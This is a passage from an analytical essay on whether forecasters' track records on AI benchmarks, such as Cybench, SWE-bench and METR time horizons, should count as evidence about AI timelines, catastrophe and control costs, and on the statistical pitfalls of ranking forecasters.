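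The Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The third premise could still be true, because accurate people might be better judges of long-range risk and still disagree about it. But it doesn't help in choosing a number, because weighting estimates by accuracy barely changes the average if accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, as with non-response bias. The test was weak, since most of the questions weren't about AI, and accuracy on AI questions alone might be related to views about AI risk.

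For that reason, the argument works better for timelines than for catastrophe. A forecaster who keeps underestimating what AI can do next year has a reason to expect AGI sooner. Even the most bullish forecasters have moved their dates forward. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, write that they all now think 2027 is likely. The 2022 tournament will provide a longer-range test in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

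But the camps in the collaboration disagreed about what effects AI would have, even though they nearly agreed about how capable it would become. A skeptic could have been wrong about every benchmark in the table and still be right that people will keep control of AI.

There are also doubts about the link to timelines. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that benchmark designers favor tasks a computer can mark, which leaves out much of what makes real work messy. Naam estimates from other benchmarks that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Company data imply about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The gap is so large that it probably reflects differences in what the benchmarks and the companies count as a task and as a success. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies'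 tasks may be impossible. Still, someone who predicts benchmark scores perfectly could be badly wrong about when AI will replace a research team.

### Offense, defense and control costs

Cybench is the benchmark most closely related to the offense-defense balance. The volunteers forecast 62%, and the outcome was 82%. Someone who predicted 82% would have known that AI was about to get much better at breaking into computers. But defenders can use the same tools, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which side gains more depends on how many security holes each side finds, which nobody can infer from a benchmark score.

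The Cybench forecasts missed partly because many volunteers wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This cause is more relevant than the others because the cost of control depends heavily on how companies behave under pressure. Questions about that behavior would be better seed questions for control costs than another question about mathematics scores.

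Forecasts on these subjects are also hard to score because many are conditional. The LEAP panel's estimates of cybercrime losses in 2026 depend on whether AI progress is slow or rapid by 2030. The FBI's total should be available next year, but nobody will know until 2030 which estimate to compare it with.

Skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that the AI forecasters of about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. Human experts may differ, but the result shows that skill at one kind of question doesn't guarantee equal skill at the other. The Institute is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision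 and replay it many times to find the decision's true effect, which they can't do for a real policy such as a 90-day wait between AI models in 2026.

There seem to be no scored forecasts of control costs. Organizers could collect some by asking experts, before each major release, how many days the outside safety tests will take and which features the developer will hold back. At two questions per release, five releases would supply EFSA's minimum of ten seed questions, and the leading companies together release five models within a few months.

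### Picking winners after the fact

The Forecasting Research Institute says it is excited to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench, and to see what they believe about other topics. This is worth doing, but it can easily mislead.

One problem is that luck can make a forecaster look skilled. AI Digest's survey has ten settled questions. If all 421 volunteers had answered ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, we would expect four or five of them to get at least nine right.

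Accuracy rankings also mislead when almost everyone errs in the same direction. If forecasts run from 5% to 50% and the outcome is 53%, the most accurate people are the ones who guessed highest. An organizer who then finds that the "best" forecasters expect AGI soon has learned very little, because the ranking selected people who expect rapid progress. A fair set of questions needs some outcomes above the typical forecast and some below it, such as SWE-bench scores and public concern, which the volunteers overestimated.

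Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), published on 5 March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. By November METR's figure had risen to 27 hours, which was measured on a different set of tasks but is close to her January forecast. Anyone ranking forecasters in March would have marked her down for a forecast that may turn out to be fairly accurate.

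Some decline after a top result is normal. If people's scores in one year and the next had a correlation of 0.3, someone who finished third of 421 should expect to finish at about the 77th percentile the following year. Organizers can guard against all this by choosing the questions and the scoring rule before any answers are known, and by checking that the winners also do well on a second batch of questions.

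### The case for using a weak record

A supporter of track records can reply that people have to trust somebody, and that without records they will trust titles and fame. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasts in the 1980s after noticing that highly respected analysts fundamentally disagreed about how the Cold War was going. Eminence can't show which of two equally eminent people is right when they contradict each other, but a track record has at least some connection to being right about something.

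That is a good reply, and it applies to superforecasters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits them with a record of accuracy "over short time horizons". They earned the title mostly by forecasting subjects other than AI, so on AI the title is partly a matter of reputation, and their recent scores on AI questions are better evidence.

How far a record should move anyone depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a reader is undecided between two groups, and the record favors one by 2.8 to 1, as in the 2022 tournament. The chance that this group understands AI better is then 74%. If the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that such understanding carries over to catastrophe, and that otherwise the groups are equally likely to be right, the chance that the favored group is right about catastrophe is

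$$0.2 \times 74\% + 0.8 \times 50\% \approx 55\%.$$

Using the 65-to-1 figure, which wrongly treats the four outcomes as independent, would raise this only to 60%. More benchmark questions can't raise it above 60% without better evidence that the skill carries over.

Besides choosing experts by record or reputation, organizers can give everyone equal weight, which in the 2022 tournament did much better than relying on a typical individual. For next year's benchmark scores, they can also extend the existing trend, a method that neither the individuals nor the group medians beat. No comparable trend exists for a catastrophe that hasn't happened or a safety rule that nobody has tried.
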